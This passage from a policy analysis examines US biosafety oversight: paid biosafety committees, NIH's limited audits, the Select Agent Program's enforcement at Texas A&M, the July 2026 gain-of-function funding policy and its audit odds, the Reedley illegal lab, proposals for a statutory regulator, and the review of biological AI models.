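The accusation against the companies is therefore plausible but untested. The figures that could confirm it aren't public, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is false. Nor does it show that the companies are worse than universities, where the people reviewing a project usually work for the institution that will carry it out.

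### What hired committees may do better

Dunn argued in 2001 that her company's model reduced conflicts of interest because most of the voting members had no affiliation with the site. The model does reduce the conflicts that arise inside a university, since a core expert employed elsewhere gains nothing from the site's grants and doesn't need its senior researchers' votes for tenure. But it also creates a new conflict, because the company wants to keep the site as a client.

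Local members may be a weaker safeguard than they appear. Gillum wondered whether hired committees "truly represent the institution and the community". He said that companies had asked him to serve as a community member even though he was a prominent biosafety expert. He still believed that the committees met NIH's requirements.

Hired committees probably do give small sites more expertise. WCG's clients are mainly small clinics, surgical centres and doctors' offices, according to NIH (2026). Advarra's staff told NIH (2026) that more gene transfer trials were taking place in small and sometimes rural locations, which often have no biosafety expert. A clinic like that could hardly assemble five competent reviewers by itself. Without a hired committee, it may end up with a very poor one or host no trial at all.

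The companies also have an interest in how much review NIH requires. Staff at Sabai Global warned NIH (2026) that reducing committee oversight of gene transfer trials might leave a gap, because the FDA's review of the trials doesn't cover biosafety. They may well be right, but their employer sells the reviews that would fill that gap. These companies do well when the rules require many reviews and each one is quick, neither of which depends on the quality of the reviews.

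Shared experts should at least make decisions more consistent. In *Biosafety Oversight*, Daniel Kavanagh, a scientific adviser at WCG, separates the risks of the product, which should be much the same everywhere, from the risks of facilities and training, which depend on the site (Kavanagh, 2021). Since NIH stopped reviewing gene therapy trials centrally, each site's committee has had to assess both. A company can assess the product once and apply the result at every site it serves, so two clinics are less likely to get different answers about the same virus.

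The drawback is that a mistake would spread just as widely. If the same experts review a product at all 68 sites and miss a danger at one, they will probably miss it at the others too, whereas one of 68 independent committees may notice it.

Kavanagh proposed that a federal committee publicly assess the risks of each general class of product to guide the local committees. The proposal is more credible because Kavanagh advises the companies, which would lose some of their discretion under it. It would also limit how lenient a paid reviewer could be about the product, though not about the clinic. The draft policy doesn't adopt the idea and leaves the local committees to judge both the product and the clinic.

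## How little the federal government checks, and what changed in 2026

A federal agency could test the suspicion that some committees are too lenient by regularly comparing their decisions with the rules, but NIH has mostly not done this. It keeps a register of committees, reads the accident reports that institutions send, and for some years sent staff on prearranged visits. It can also stop an institution's funding, but there seems to be no public record of whether, or how often, it has done so over a committee's failings.

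These kinds of oversight reveal different things. Registration shows that a committee formally exists. An incident report shows that something went wrong and that somebody was willing to report it. An education visit shows how a committee works when it has had time to prepare. An audit checks decisions against the rules even if nobody has complained. Sanctions give institutions a reason to take the other checks seriously.

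The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins, and Congress gave it powers that NIH lacks.

| Type of check | NIH and the biosafety committees | Federal Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yearly list of members | Compulsory before an institution may hold an agent; the FBI screens everyone with access |
| Incident reports | Significant accidents and violations, within 30 days | Any theft, loss or release, on discovery |
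| Education | Training, a self-assessment checklist and, in the past, site visits | Workshops, guidance and training videos |
| Inspection or audit | No audits as of 2022 | Before registration, at renewal and sometimes without notice |
| Sanctions | Can stop funding; no public count of cases | Suspensions and fines |

### Incident reports and site visits

NIH learns about accidents from the institutions where they happen. Hugh Auchincloss, then deputy director of NIH's infectious disease institute, explained the process to the House subcommittee that also heard from Hammond (Auchincloss 2007, *Protecting the Public Health*). He said that when an accident involved recombinant DNA, a root-cause analysis let NIH judge whether the institution had responded adequately. Most of the other help he described for the committees was education, such as day-long training sessions and conference exhibits.

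The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of these reports, which describe hundreds of accidents. In one, a ferret inoculated with the reconstructed 1918 flu virus bit a researcher at New York's Mount Sinai School of Medicine, who then had to quarantine at home. The reports show that scientists and biosafety officers varied widely in how seriously they took errors.

NIH's replies could be brief. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative group that sues for government records, published one from April 2020. An NIH official wrote that the institution's actions "appear appropriate" and that NIH needed no further information. One email can't show how NIH handles serious cases, and many accidents probably need no more than a brief reply. But the official relied on the institution's own account, and NIH would not have learned of an accident that a laboratory didn't report.

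NIH visited some committees. In undated answers about its site-visit programme, NIH said it mainly aimed to make institutions more aware of the rules and learn what difficulties they faced. Its staff and a contractor, the Constella Group, planned to visit a representative mix of universities, companies, hospitals and government laboratories. They would write to each institution first and agree on a date.

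Before the visit, the institution had to send two years of minutes and a list of every registered project with its biosafety level. NIH also asked for any reports of accidents and violations from the previous five years. The team then interviewed people including the committee's chair, a senior administrator and several investigators, but did not routinely inspect laboratories. It sent its findings in writing and did not expect to come back. If the team found a violation, NIH would "work with the institution to rectify any problems".

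NIH was still scheduling visits in 2014. Emory University (2014) told its researchers that an NIH team would come on March 18 to "review and evaluate" compliance, with a focus on the biosafety committee. Ten years earlier, Emory's committee was among those whose minutes contained no reviews of research.

Jessica Tucker of NIH told Undark in 2022 that the agency did not audit committees. She said it worked with institutions on compliance problems "as they arise". Her statement can be reconciled with the visits, because most people would not call a visit an audit if the institution prepares for it and it ends in advice. But the records NIH collected before the visits would have supported a fairly good audit. Undark also reported that NIH did no other proactive oversight of the committees, which suggests that the visits had stopped by then.

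NIH had not decided how many visits to make when it wrote its answers. It doesn't seem to have published a total since, or a list of the problems its teams commonly found. This is unfortunate, because even a few dozen visits to a representative sample could have shown what share of committees were reviewing research properly, a question Hammond's surveys left open.

NIH also visits institutions to see how well they understand federal grant rules in general. It describes its relationship with them as "predicated on trust".

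### Withdrawing money

NIH's main penalty is the threat to end funding. "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick," Tucker said in an article on bird flu accidents in The Intercept (2022). The article said NIH's oversight staff had a reputation for timidity and for settling most problems through polite dialogue.

The best-documented failures fit that description. At The Institute for Genomic Research, NIH closed the case once the committee had reviewed nine projects that it should have reviewed years earlier. At Virginia Tech, NIH made the committee re-review all the relevant research on campus. That must have been a lot of work, and it may have improved safety more than a fine would have. But the published accounts of the two cases don't mention any loss of funding.

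NIH has reason to be cautious about ending a grant, because doing so punishes students and technicians who had no part in the violation and wastes money NIH has already spent. Officials with few milder penalties available will often choose to talk to the institution instead. Institutions can presumably predict this, which weakens the threat of ending a grant.

Under a 2025 executive order, NIH paused work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the pause in place. The pause applied to a type of research, whether or not the laboratories involved had broken any rule.

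### The Select Agent Program and Texas A&M

The Select Agent Program began with a 1996 law on transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended it to anyone who possesses or uses such agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. An institution must name a responsible official, write security, biosafety and emergency plans, and get federal approval for certain experiments.

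Inspectors visit before an institution first registers and again when it renews. They may also come after an accident, a reported violation or a change to the laboratory, and the regulations allow them to arrive unannounced. HHS (2009), a task force report from the Department of Health and Human Services, records 820 inspections by CDC and 268 by the Department of Agriculture between 2003 and May 2009, or roughly 170 a year combined.

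In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select agent list, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne microbes. The university did not immediately tell CDC, as the law required. *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, a news article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, reports that two months later, three other workers had contact with the bacterium that causes Q fever. Blood tests revealed the contact, but none of the three fell ill. The university did not report that incident either.

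Hammond's Sunshine Project uncovered both incidents. It obtained the documents by requesting them under Texas's public information law, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The law covers Texas A&M because it is a state university. A private university or company that had the same accidents could have refused the request.

The university told CDC about the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year after doctors had confirmed it. CDC then acted quickly, ordering a halt to the *Brucella* work on April 20, and extended the order to all select agents on June 30, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). CDC staff spent five days at the university in July, and on August 31 the agency issued a 21-page report and kept the suspension in force. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order before,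 according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. *Select Agents and Toxins*, the penalty record kept by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), identifies it only as a Texas university. Besides the late reports, the allegations included aerosol experiments without the necessary approval, researchers who handled select agents without clearance or adequate training, and missing records of who had entered at least seven laboratory rooms. The university denied liability, as every institution that settled such a case had done.

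The university's president said the fine set a new standard of accountability, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. Hammond called the violations the most egregious of their kind ever made public but did not know "how much of a deterrent a million dollars is". A biodefence centre at the university had an $18 million federal grant, so the fine alone might not have worried its managers much. The suspension was probably worse, since it stopped all select agent work for months.

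The Texas A&M case, often cited as proof that a statute works better than grant conditions, does show that a statute makes punishment more credible. CDC could stop work on one agent, then on all of them, while the inspector general pursued a fine. The case is much weaker evidence that inspectors find problems, because an outsider found these accidents through a records request, just as Hammond had found the inactive committees.

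### Whether inspection worked

The inspector general also alleged that the university's responsible official had failed to correct deficiencies found in annual inspections. It is unclear from the record whether federal or university staff carried out those inspections.

The programme has continued to impose penalties. Judicial Watch (2022) published a Department of Agriculture letter that suspended an institution's registration in February 2021, a month after a four-day inspection. Inspectors had found violations of seven sections of the regulations, including those on security, biosafety and training. In that case the inspection itself led to the suspension, which is how the system is supposed to work.

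In 2013 GAO found no national standards for designing, building, operating or maintaining a high-containment laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023). Inspectors can check compliance with the select agent regulations, but they have less basis for judging the building itself. GAO later reported that oversight of these laboratories was fragmented and relied on self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In 2017 GAO published a report on the need for coordinated action to improve the Select Agent Program's oversight.

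Staff at one of CDC's own laboratories sent a sample of anthrax that they wrongly thought was dead to a low-security laboratory, and a week passed before CDC realised that it might be alive. Nobody caught anthrax, but doctors monitored 81 people, partly because CDC had not accurately recorded who had entered restricted areas. A congressional audit concluded that gaps in federal oversight had contributed to the lapse, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2017). CDC was both a regulator and the operator of the laboratory, much as NIH enforces biosafety rules in its own buildings.

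Legal authority to inspect does not guarantee routine inspections. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, can inspect almost any private laboratory. HHS counted about 1,577 inspections of research facilities by OSHA and its state counterparts from 1995 to 2007, but nearly three-quarters were unplanned. Many followed employee complaints, and few of the facilities were high-containment laboratories.

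None of these findings shows how many accidents inspection prevented, which would be very hard to measure. They suggest that inspection is better at catching visible faults, such as missing training records, than infections a university has chosen not to report. Inspection still catches more than NIH could by waiting for institutions to contact it.

### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is meant to check one decision much more closely. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes.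 Research that is merely capable of producing such an outcome and such harm is "potential" gain-of-function research, which can receive federal money after a national review.

A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The investigator decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. The institution also attests that the investigator is right, and a designated official certifies that the application is truthful.
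2. If the project might qualify, the investigator and the institutional review entity (IRE), the local committee for such research, write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for any that the institution has misclassified.
4. If the agency is still interested in a potential gain-of-function project, the investigator and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
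5. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single national panel, considers these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Emergencies and critical national security work can get a review within 30 days.
6. The agency makes the funding decision. If it funds the project, the IRE must check at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

An investigator who later finds that the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research has to stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

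The policy moves the hardest judgement away from the institution, but the institution still supplies most of the evidence. The IRE prepares its assessment "in conjunction with" the investigator, so the reviewer helps to write the applicant's case. The IRE must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages but doesn't require institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee, and it doesn't require an IRE to publish minutes. Federal funding agencies set up the ITPRB and officials sit on it, although its name suggests a body outside the government. It will publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

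The policy now requires any institution that takes federal life sciences money to look for potential gain-of-function research, including work it pays for itself, and to report it each year to its main federal funder. Under this rule, NIH would have heard about Boston University's hybrid coronavirus experiment, though possibly after the scientists had finished it, and only if the university had classified it as potential gain-of-function research.

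Agencies had 90 days from July 20, 2026, to set up the ITPRB (October 18) and 120 days to issue guidance (November 17). Institutions have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to form their IREs. NIH will process the paused projects once the guidance and the review body exist.

### The odds of catching a wrong attestation

Every later step depends on the investigator's answer at the first. If the investigator submits a negative attestation, which states that the project falls outside the restricted categories, no IRE has to analyse it and the ITPRB won't see it unless the funding agency notices a mistake. Biosafety committees have the same weakness when scientists wrongly classify projects as exempt.

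The July policy lets the ITPRB randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, a safeguard that the committee system never had. If an investigator makes the same wrong attestation in three proposals and the panel audits at the full 25%, the chance that it audits at least one of the three is about 58% (1 − 0.75³).

An audit may also miss the error. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance of catching it in any one proposal is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Over three proposals, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.875³, or about 33%.

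The result depends heavily on the audit rate, and 25% is a ceiling.

| Share of attestations audited | Chance of at least one audit in three proposals | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 33% |
| 10% | 27% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.5% |

These figures assume that all three proposals enter the pool, that the panel picks each one independently, and that the funding agency doesn't notice the error first. They also assume that missing the error in one audit doesn't make missing it in the next more likely. That last assumption is optimistic, because if the proposals share the same misleading description, an auditor fooled once may be fooled every time. In the extreme case, where half of all errors are invisible to any auditor, the chance of catching this error at the full rate falls from 33% to 29%.

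The panel may struggle to audit anywhere near 25% of proposals. If agencies considered 20,000 life sciences proposals in a year, a number chosen only for illustration, 25% would be 5,000 audits, or about 20 every working day, on top of the panel's 90-day reviews. The panel could work faster by only reading each proposal, but then it would miss any experiment the investigator left out.

Even at the full rate, a wrong attestation in a first proposal would go undetected seven times out of eight, and the work could begin. The penalty is so large that even a low chance of detection may deter a scientist from lying, but it does not deter one who honestly misjudges the project.

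Random audits would also let the panel estimate how often attestations are wrong. If it audited 1,000 and found 10 wrong, it could estimate an error rate of about 1%, or 2% if audits find half the errors. NIH has never had such an estimate for the projects that scientists classify as exempt. A government that let AI developers classify their own models would need one too.

### Vague definitions and heavy penalties

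An agency can revoke current funding at once and bar a violator from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It may treat one person's violation as the institution's, so a single scientist could in principle put a whole university's grants at risk. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who lie to get federal money.

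Researchers have good reason to object that the definitions are vague. One of the seven outcomes is altering an agent's host range. Adapting a coronavirus to infect mice alters its host range, and laboratories do this to test vaccines and treatments. The work falls under the policy only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". These can include harm to the economy or the environment, and the policy's examples extend to hunting and fishing.

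The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would generally expect it to happen with a "non-trivial likelihood", which rules out results that are possible but highly unlikely. But it gives no number for that likelihood, and the experts in Greene and colleagues' study disagreed widely about milder projects than these. The policy also doesn't specify what a modified virus should be compared with, which was the main scientific dispute in Boston.

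A list of named agents would be clearer, and earlier federal policy on dual-use research relied on one. The Congressional Research Service reports the objection that using a list means assuming "we already know what to worry about". A definition by outcome can cover a virus nobody has seen before, but it has to be somewhat vague to do so. The agencies could reduce the vagueness by including in their guidance worked examples of ordinary experiments that do and don't qualify.

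The more serious worry is that the policy will discourage useful research. Investigators can be penalised for failing to recognise and report unexpected gain-of-function results, as well as for deliberately signing a false attestation. A cautious university might respond by declaring every doubtful project, which would swamp the reviewers, or by steering its staff away from the field. The policy explicitly permits the development of essential medical products, but that won't reassure a virologist whose basic research is years away from any product.

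Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty, as NIH has hesitated to withdraw grants. They could choose a shorter ban, since five years is the maximum. If the early cases lead only to letters and retraining, the policy will probably lose much of its deterrent effect.

### Assurances and near misses in the draft

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would give the agency a milder penalty for the committees. An institution would need a written assurance of compliance before doing any research the policy covers, and NIH could restrict or withdraw that assurance. A restriction could presumably apply to one kind of work, much as CDC first stopped only the *Brucella* research at Texas A&M. NIH could also attach special conditions to a grant and consider past violations in future funding decisions.

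The draft encourages confidential near-miss reports, which would go to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. The center would remove identifying details and look for patterns across laboratories, such as a type of glove or cage that keeps failing.

Confidentiality should produce more honest reports, but if one university had a near miss every month, the centre might know and NIH would not. The boundary between confidential and compulsory reports is also unclear. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, institutions would have to tell NIH about equipment failures that could have led to a release, even if the backup systems worked, and many people would call that a near miss.

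The draft doesn't list inspections or audits of committees among NIH's duties. NIH would approve assurances, answer incident reports and check that institutions had responded properly to accidents. The Select Agent Program inspects a laboratory before renewing its registration, but an institution could apparently renew its assurance every four years without a visit from NIH.

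## Who falls outside a system built on grant conditions, and the case for a statutory regulator

An institution that takes no federal money needs no assurance and signs no attestations. NIH's rules bind a university only because it accepted them along with a grant, so a company that has signed nothing can't breach them.

The NIH Guidelines cover more than the research NIH funds. If a university has one NIH grant to study an engineered virus and a donor pays for an unrelated virus project there, the Guidelines cover both. Otherwise the university could avoid review by paying for its riskiest project with private money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that the Guidelines' structure lets them apply to a whole institution, and that some other federal agencies make them a condition of their own grants.

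The two federal documents of 2026 keep this approach but change what triggers it and what it covers.

| | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH Biosafety Policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that brings an institution in | NIH funding for work with engineered genetic material | Any NIH funding | Any federal funding for life sciences research |
| Research covered, whoever pays | Work with engineered genetic material | Biomedical laboratory work with most biohazards that could harm people | All life sciences research, which the institution must screen for gain-of-function work |
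| Institutions without that money | Free to ignore the rules | "Encouraged" to follow them | "Strongly encouraged" to follow them |

Under the draft, a college whose only NIH grant paid for a survey of sleep habits would need a committee for its infectious disease laboratories. The committee would have to review unmodified pathogens and toxins as well as engineered ones. But the draft omits modified plants, which the current Guidelines cover, and deliberate releases outside the laboratory. Its definition of a biological agent also appears to exclude unmodified microbes that sicken only animals. NIH asked commenters to identify "inadvertent gaps" and to suggest how it might encourage voluntary compliance by institutions without NIH money, which it cannot compel to comply.

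The U.S. government concedes the same limit in the first footnote of the July policy, which says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by U.S. entities. An interagency group is to explore new laws and regulations, including for privately funded work.

The July policy prohibits only federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which leaves a gap even inside a university that takes federal money. The university must include privately funded gain-of-function research in its yearly report, but the policy only encourages it to make plans to prevent or stop the dangerous kind. A foundation could apparently pay for an experiment that the government refuses to fund. The university would then have to report the experiment to the agency that decides on its next grants, which might be enough of a deterrent.

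### Companies with private money

A company funded entirely by investors can engineer viruses without a biosafety committee. It must still obey workplace safety law, and the Select Agent Program's rules if it holds a listed agent. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. The share outside the NIH rules is probably smaller, since some of those companies hold NIH grants. Nobody knows how much of the work would count as high-risk if the federal rules applied to it.

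The government doesn't have a complete count of high-containment laboratories. In 2022 the Select Agent Program had registered 187 entities with level 3 laboratories and 8 with level 4. A laboratory that handles no listed agents doesn't have to register, so the true totals may be higher.

Many companies set up committees anyway, but a company that volunteers can withdraw, as 17 did after Edward Hammond asked for their minutes. The July policy adds some pressure by warning that institutions without equivalent oversight may find it harder to get federal grants and contracts later. The warning matters to a vaccine company hoping to supply the government, but much less to one that sells only to private customers.

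A company might also be able to take federal money and still keep most of its research outside the July policy. The policy defines a research institution as a legal entity, so a parent company could perhaps put its grants in one subsidiary and its private laboratories in another, an arrangement the policy doesn't address.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, medical-grade freezers and mice, according to Newsweek. CDC investigators said they found at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). CDC did not test the samples, so the investigators had apparently relied on labels.

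The laboratory belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, whose company sold COVID tests. It had moved from nearby Fresno after a customer sued. The court hearing that commercial dispute had ordered an inspection in Fresno, which found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California.

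Officials' authority to act after finding the laboratory is in dispute. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2023 that a CDC official had told the city it was illegal for the agency to test samples not expressly labelled as select agents. The city manager asked whether a terrorist could defeat CDC by peeling the label off a vial. The official replied that CDC would have no authority to test it and that this was a known gap. The committee thought the official had misstated the law, since CDC had tested unlabelled powder during the 2001 anthrax attacks. Newsweek reported that CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism of the agency.

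Local officials destroyed the samples under a court order. They and their contractors reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but CDC staff didn't recall the label and no photograph was available. The FDA, CDC and FBI later concluded that the animals and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and had posed no risk to humans. The agencies are probably right about the purpose, but nobody can now test the unlabelled vials to check their conclusion about risk.

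A jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts in 2026. The counts were for fraud, distributing adulterated and misbranded tests, and lying to the FDA. None was for keeping pathogens without a licence, although headlines referred to an illegal biolab. According to KMJ, the court set a hearing on his motion for a new trial for November 16 and his sentencing for December 14.

The Reedley case, often cited as an argument for a national regulator, supports only part of that argument. A statute could have given officials an obvious offence to charge and a clear power to seize and test the vials, but it would not have helped them find the building. Zhu gave federal investigators a false name and is unlikely to have registered his laboratory just because the law required it.

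Tracking the supply of pathogens might identify laboratories that fall outside grant conditions. The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (2026) would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep logbooks so that investigators could trace who bought what. Senators introduced it in March, two months after police and the FBI raided a similar laboratory in Las Vegas, which Capitol Releases also links to Zhu. The House version had stalled in committee by February, according to Ripon Advance's *Kiley seeks action on stalled bill to end illegal bio labs*. The city and county of Fresno have both adopted ordinances for private laboratories that handle infectious material, according to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa.

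### A foreign partner

When a US university passes part of an NIH grant to a laboratory abroad, the grant's conditions apply there too. The draft applies to research that NIH supports "in whole or in part". Read literally, it would also cover the foreign institution's other work with biohazards, because it makes no exception for overseas institutions. NIH would struggle to check compliance, given that it would not even say whether it had registered the Wuhan institute's committee.

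The July policy is stricter about where the money goes. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. For potentially threatening work in other countries, the agency must first assess whether the foreign institution can provide adequate oversight. Investigators have to name their foreign collaborators and report any changes, but collaborators who take no American money have made no commitments to the US government.

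A new US statute would help least with foreign laboratories, since American inspectors have no right to enter them. Congress could forbid US scientists to take part in certain work abroad, but US control over the laboratories would still depend mostly on funding. Even a country with a strong domestic regulator would therefore need grant conditions to influence work abroad.

### Boston and Cambridge

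Boston and Cambridge require a committee regardless of who funds the research. Under Cambridge's 1977 ordinance, a start-up with only private investors has much the same duty as Harvard, and Boston's extra review of research at biosafety levels 3 and 4 also applies to companies.

The two cities have one of the world's densest concentrations of biotechnology companies, so a compulsory committee evidently doesn't drive the industry away. This is weaker evidence about a national rule, because companies go there for the universities and the staff, and might accept costs that they would not accept elsewhere. Both cities also have officials who understand laboratories, which a small town like Reedley can't be expected to have. And a company that dislikes a city's rules can avoid them by moving a few miles, which is easier than escaping a federal statute.

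### The main proposals

The best-developed proposal in Congress is the Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board of nine people: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. Anyone who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years would be ineligible.

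Applicants for federal life sciences money would state under penalty of perjury whether their project was high-risk. That term covers experiments that may make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, and other work on such pathogens that someone could readily misuse. The funding agency would send these projects to the board, which would have 120 days to decide by majority vote whether the agency could fund them. Its decision would bind the agency, whereas the ITPRB only makes recommendations. The board would also set minimum containment, security and staff-screening requirements for each project.

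The board could also call in other projects for review. Agencies would have to notify it at least 30 days before making any life sciences award, including those that applicants had declared harmless. With at most 25 staff besides the director, the board could read only a fraction of these notices closely. If there were 20,000 a year, again an illustrative number, 25 staff would have 800 each.

The bill would create a board to regulate federal funding rather than laboratories themselves. It doesn't cover companies that take no federal money, and it gives the board no explicit power to inspect premises. A scientist who knowingly made a false statement would face proceedings to bar them from federal funding, which is close to the penalty in the July policy.

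A Senate committee advanced the bill on July 30, 2025, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, and reported it to the full Senate that September. AIP lists no action on the House version after its introduction in March 2025. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

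Some scholars want a body with a wider remit. In a 2022 article in *Health Security*, Ryan Ritterson and colleagues called for a national agency for biorisk management. The Congressional Research Service cites the article for suggesting that a new regulator, independent of the agencies that fund research, might be needed to coordinate and enforce the rules. Congress could also combine the existing policies into a single framework, possibly one that includes private laboratories, without creating a new agency. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, and Robert Moffit support the narrower Senate bill in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026). They had earlier argued for moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission.

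### How good the arguments are

The best argument for a statute is that it could cover all laboratories, however they are funded. A virus that escapes from a private laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a university, but grant conditions don't apply to a private laboratory that takes no government money. GAO and the government's biosecurity advisory board have both recommended extending oversight to some privately funded research. There is no good evidence that companies outside the rules have more accidents, but they don't have to report most accidents to NIH, so such evidence would be hard to get.

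Independence from the funder is supported by less evidence, since nobody knows whether a separate agency would have been stricter than NIH. Independence is also hard to write into law. The Senate bill lets board members keep outside jobs if federal ethics officials approve, and it doesn't generally bar them from holding grants. A university scientist funded by NIH could apparently help decide which projects NIH may fund.

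A power to inspect would probably make the most practical difference, because NIH now gets so much of its information from the institutions themselves. The main evidence of how inspection would work is the Select Agent Program, which has a mixed record. The scale would also be different, since that program had 234 registered entities in 2022, while a single company that sells committee services has a network of more than 1,500 clinical sites.

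The Senate bill would keep the local committees and add a board to set minimum containment for laboratories. Opponents worry about losing local knowledge, because the board would never have seen the laboratories and would use documents that came largely from the applicants. This would be a serious fault if the board replaced the committees. Under the bill, though, a committee that knew a laboratory's ventilation was unreliable could still ask for more than the minimum.

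The objection about delay has historical support, since researchers in the 1970s soon tired of waiting for NIH to approve every change. The Senate bill would let an agency fund emergency research temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days. It offers no such protection to ordinary projects if the board misses its 120-day deadline.

Political control of the board is a risk. The president would appoint all nine members, with Senate confirmation required only for the executive director, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. But grant conditions are also exposed to politics. An executive order was enough to pause a whole category of research in 2025, and a board whose members had fixed terms might be somewhat harder to pressure.

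The cost is hard to judge. The Senate bill authorises $30 million a year, less than a thousandth of NIH's budget, but that sum doesn't cover routine laboratory inspections or what institutions would spend on compliance. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the present system argue new rules could discourage innovation or send research to more permissive countries, but it gives no figures for either effect.

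### Keeping the committees under a regulator

A statute can leave local review in place. Even Kennedy's 1977 bill would apparently have kept local committees beneath its national commission, and Boston still has reviewers at both levels.

Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 created a national Gene Technology Regulator and made unauthorised work with genetically modified organisms an offence, regardless of who funds it. Institutional committees assess a listed class of lower-risk laboratory work, which their institutions report to the regulator. Riskier work needs a licence from the regulator, and the local committee reviews the application first. The regulator also has inspectors. This is good evidence that a statutory system can still use local knowledge, though it doesn't show that such a system prevents more accidents than grant conditions do.

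An American version could give the regulator the tasks that don't depend on conditions at a particular laboratory: keeping a register of laboratories, deciding which experiments are exempt, and judging the risk of a new agent once for all laboratories. Committees would decide whether a particular laboratory and its staff were ready for the work. The regulator would inspect a sample of laboratories and compare its findings with the committees' decisions.

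Such a regulator could also suspend a failed committee's authority and review that institution's projects itself until the committee improved. At Virginia Tech, NIH instead left the failed committee to recheck its own approvals.

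## Who would review biological AI models: present rules and proposals

No federal law requires anyone to review a biological AI model before its developer releases it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, Congress has not given any agency broad powers over AI, in biology or elsewhere. Some institutions and developers arrange reviews anyway, and several groups want to make review more regular or compulsory. Their proposals differ on who should do the review and whether it should examine the model, its training data or the people who want to use it.

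### The computational clause

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy mostly does not restrict computational research. Work done entirely on a computer (in silico research) "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if it produces designs for new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make an agent from such a design, if the work would count as dangerous or potential gain-of-function research.

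Suppose a university laboratory uses a federal grant to train a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. The policy does not require a risk review before the laboratory trains or publishes the model. If a colleague then applies for federal money to build one of the predicted viruses, the university's institutional review entity (IRE) and the national review panel would probably have to assess the project. By then the model would be public, and someone without federal funding could use it without telling anyone.

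The model's developers might still have to attest whether their project meets the definitions, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research and requires this attestation for life sciences proposals. For a purely computational project, the truthful answer would nearly always be no, because both definitions concern research "with a biological agent", and a computer model isn't one. A random audit could therefore select a modelling project, but the auditor would check whether the scientists planned laboratory work, not whether the model was dangerous.

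The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the research and where. Agencies cannot fund even a harmless modelling project in a country of concern, but they can fund an American model that could help design a dangerous virus.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will also convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy sets no deadline for convening the group and gives it no power to examine a model or demand information from a developer. The Nextgov article *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's role by describing it as an oversight body that will review the technology's use.

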